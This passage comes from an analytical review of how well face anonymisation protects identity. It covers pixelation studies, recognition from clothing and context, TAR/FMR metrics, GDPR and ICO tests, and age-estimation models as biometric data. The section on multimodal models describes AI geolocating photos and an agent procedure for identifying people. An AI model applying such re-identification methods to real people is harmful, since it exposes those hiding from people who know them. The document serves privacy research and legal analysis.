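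Pixelation that makes strangers' faces hard to match can still leave familiar people recognisable. Bindemann, Attard and colleagues, in *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar-face matching*, found that people matched strangers' faces to clear photographs at close to chance when the pixelated face was eight pixels wide. Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007), in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media*, used the same width on famous people, showing each to 36 viewers for three seconds. When only the face was pixelated, viewers named at least 45 per cent of the people they knew. Across all conditions, they also gave names to 7.8 per cent of the unknown people included in the test. Covering the hair as well lowered recognition at eight pixels, so viewers had relied partly on hair. Lander, Bruce and Hill, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring*, found that viewers recognised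 famous faces better in moving clips than in stills, so pixelation may hide identity less well in video.

Anonymization methods that come with a proof may also protect people less well from viewers who know them. *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, reports that people can identify faces in blends of up to eight images, and familiar faces more easily than unfamiliar ones. k-Same's $1/k$ bound doesn't rule out a colleague recognizing a friend in an average of five faces, although nobody seems to have tested this on k-Same's own output.

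Human and machine results sometimes agree. *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (2024) describes a study in which about 30 people compared anonymised faces with other photographs of the same people, and their answers were consistent with the recognisers' results. The task doesn't require knowing the people in the photographs, so the agreement is little evidence of whether friends and colleagues would recognise an anonymised face.

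### Identified without the face

In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) blacked out people's whole heads in photographs from Flickr. Their system learned each person from about ten tagged pictures, using the head, the body and the scene. It then had to identify which of the tagged people appeared in a new picture.

| New picture | Head visible | Head blacked out | Always naming the commonest person |
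|---|---|---|---|
| From the same event as the tagged ones | 91.5% | 80.9% | 1.0% |
| From a different day | 47.4% | 14.7% | 4.7% |

People wear the same clothes throughout an event, so hiding the head lowered the system's recognition rate by only about ten percentage points. Clothing lost most of its value as a clue when the photos came from different days. Anonymising one face in a wedding album therefore does little to protect that person if they are tagged in the other pictures. These are validation figures for a system built on networks that are now ten years old.

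Context doesn't always help as much. In a second experiment, Burton and colleagues covered parts of familiar people in three-second security clips. Covering the body lowered recognition slightly, while covering the head lowered it sharply, even though viewers could still see the person's walk, build and clothes. Unlike Oh and colleagues' system, the viewers had no pictures from the same day to compare with.

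In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) replaced whole pedestrians with newly drawn people who had the same pose and build but clothes in randomly chosen colours. A network trained to match people by their whole appearance then searched 5,332 altered pictures of 700 people. It ranked the right person first in 62.4 per cent of searches before alteration and 16.9 per cent after. DeepPrivacy2, a rival method, reduced this to 8.6 per cent but damaged the pictures more. A random guess would be right about once in 700 tries, so 8.6 per cent is still about 60 times chance.

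A face can also remain matchable after its main features are covered. *How much of a face is a face* tested the black bars used in medical publishing on 10,000 artificial portraits, using generative AI to fill in the covered parts. When the bar had covered only the eyes, a recogniser built on Dlib matched 98.87 per cent of the results to the originals. When the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth had all been covered, it still matched 33.93 per cent, close to the 32.8 per cent that Li and Lyu measured with Dlib. Their suspicion that Dlib relies partly on hair and outline therefore seems more likely to be right, though the new figure is reported without an FMR.

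Context can also make an employer more confident in a face match. When any of 1,000 employees could have made the anonymised video, a match left the employer only about 4 per cent sure. If the desk in the background belongs to a team of ten, the same match would leave the employer 81 per cent sure. Even if the face were perfectly anonymised, the desk would still narrow the candidates to ten people, and the speaker's voice might identify which of them made the video.

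Multimodal AI models, which take in both pictures and text, make this kind of detective work easier. Aufschläger and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, placed 99 per cent of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area from details such as street layout and architecture. In a second test, on photographs of people at private residences, o3 had a median error of 1.09 km when it could search the web and zoom in on images. These results concern locations, but newer agents also try to identify the person. *SkillRubric* (2026) includes written instructions for an agent identifying someone when the image alone isn't enough. The agent collects the strongest clues, lists a few plausible people, discards those who conflict with a clue and confirms one against the remaining clues. The instructions come without a success rate, so they show only that developers are now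 automating the task.

### When machine search is the main threat

Defenders of the TAR can accept all this and reply that machine search matters most. A friend who recognises you in a picture already knows you, but a search engine can look through billions of photographs, which no human can do, and give your name to people who have never met you. Aufschläger and colleagues make this argument for their own test, though they concede that acquaintances may still recognise people by pose and build. Guo and colleagues describe the same adversary, a scraper that collects pictures from the web and stores their embeddings for searching.

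Some evidence suggests that machines are also better than people at matching anonymised photographs. Todt and colleagues tested eleven anonymisers by asking 98 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. A recogniser generally did better than the people when it was run after reversing the anonymisation. People could choose "not sure", which may have lowered their scores. They also only compared pairs of pictures, so the result doesn't cover viewers who know the person.

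The reply holds best for holiday pictures on social media, where the friends who recognise the face are the intended audience and the danger is a stranger with a search engine. It doesn't hold when the person is hiding from somebody they know, such as an informant whose employer watches the video or a woman whose former partner does. A TAR of 0.001 could give them no protection if the hair and jacket are still in the picture.

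Where the reply does hold, it calls for a different measure than TAR at an FMR of 0.001. Wang and colleagues put the collection of Clearview, a company that sells face search, at more than 3 billion images. At that FMR, one search would return about 3 million false matches. To expect only one, the company would need an FMR of about one in 3 billion, a thousand times stricter than the 3 million non-mated pairs in *How Private is Private?* can measure. Search engines can also show only the closest matches, so a better measure for this threat is the share of searches that rank the right person first, in as large a gallery as possible.

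### What the law asks

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Recital 26 covers direct and indirect identification, by the organisation or by others, so the test is not limited to one kind of attacker. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time, the available technology and its likely development. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort.

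Whether a person is identifiable can depend on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the court held that data without names can be personal data for the sender, who holds the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. By that reasoning, a newspaper that keeps the original photograph still holds personal data after altering the face, but a reader who doesn't recognise the person might not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and the EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026.

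The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses a motivated-intruder test. The hypothetical intruder wants to identify a person but starts with no knowledge of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet and public records, and questions people who might know more. The ICO does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills or breaks the law.

The standard TAR test represents part of what this intruder can do fairly well, since running a public recogniser takes little skill. Training a network to undo the anonymisation probably takes more skill than the intruder has, unless somebody shares a trained one. But an intruder who may ask around can also show the altered picture to the person's colleagues, so the evidence should include a study with viewers who know the subjects.

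A TAR is most useful when it is high. If a free recogniser accepts 90 per cent of the altered faces at an FMR of 0.001, anyone with a set of named photographs can identify people cheaply, and the claim of anonymity fails. A low TAR shows only that one means of identification failed when tested. It does not show whether people could be identified from context or by acquaintances, and because the law considers technological development, the result also goes out of date. The right to data protection belongs to each person, whatever the average result. If 10,000 people appear in a published collection and the TAR is 0.038, about 380 of them can still be matched.

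### Age estimation as a test case

The law has a separate test for biometric data, which include face embeddings. The GDPR defines biometric data as data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural features that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. The ICO judges whether data meet this test without using other sources of information, so clues such as a desk in the background don't count. A photograph with a well-altered face could therefore yield no biometric data but still be personal data.

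Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, uses error rates to argue that neural networks that estimate age from a face do not process biometric data. The study tested 14 models, including age estimators, general-purpose image encoders and an ArcFace recogniser. For each model, Marshalkin averaged each layer's activations into an embedding and scored pairs of photographs by cosine similarity. The published figure comes from the best layer, which is fair because it favours finding a leak.

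The main results use a false match rate (FMR) of 1 per cent, because LFW has too few pairs of photographs of different people to test 0.01 per cent reliably. Marshalkin also calls the 1 per cent setting conservative, because it is 100 times more permissive than the US government's identity guidelines and the FIDO Alliance's certification rules for devices. Marshalkin reports missed matches, which the table shows as true acceptance rates (TARs). AgeDB-30 pairs photographs taken 30 years apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

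| Model | LFW, FMR 1% | LFW, FMR 0.01% | AgeDB-30, FMR 1% | CFP-FP, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace recogniser | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Commercial age estimator | 73.2% | 36.3% | 2.8% | 19.6% |
| FairFace (age, gender, race) | 42.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 5.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Chance | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

Marshalkin concludes that all the age estimators perform "at or near chance" and cannot identify individuals. That is roughly right for SSR-Net but wrong for the commercial estimator on LFW, where the TAR is 73 times chance. The 36.3 per cent TAR is even more striking. If none of LFW's 3,000 pairs of strangers matched at that threshold, the true FMR is probably below 0.001, so a match would multiply the odds that two images show the same person by at least about 360. By the standards that critics apply to anonymised faces, this would be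 a serious leak.

The US guidelines and the FIDO rules call for a device or service to miss fewer than 5 per cent of genuine matches, and the EU's border system allows less than 1 per cent, because legitimate users have to get through. Someone trying to identify strangers can tolerate missing most of them if the remaining matches are reliable. An age estimator that falls short of those standards would be unsuitable for passport control, but it might still identify people. The gap of "two orders of magnitude" is also a gap in misses, 26.8 per cent for the age estimator against 0.23 per cent for ArcFace. ArcFace accepts only 1.4 times as many genuine pairs.

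The estimator's weak results on the harder collections partly support Marshalkin, since a system that fails to match faces across poses and decades is a poor identifier. But an attacker often has a recent frontal photograph, and LFW represents that case better than the harder collections do.

Marshalkin also trained a small additional network on the commercial estimator's frozen internal numbers, using photographs labelled by person. The TAR on LFW rose to about 98 per cent at an FMR of 1 per cent, and was 83 per cent at 0.01 per cent. Some of that accuracy may come from people who appear in both LFW and the training set, Glint360K. Marshalkin argues that the combination is a new recogniser, and that if the possibility of building one made the numbers biometric, every photograph would be biometric data too, which Recital 51 of the GDPR rules out. This legal argument is reasonable, but it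 would apply equally whatever the error rates were.

Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, which makes the commercial estimator. The table's results are unfavorable to the company's own product, which makes the data more credible, though not necessarily the conclusion.

The strict rules on sensitive data may not depend on match rates. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts biometric data used "for the purpose of" uniquely identifying someone, and an age check has a different purpose. The ICO reached that view in 2022 after working with Yoti, a British age-estimation company, but left open whether the process creates biometric data. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, rejected age-estimation cameras in tobacco shops as neither necessary nor proportionate, without deciding whether they processed biometric data.
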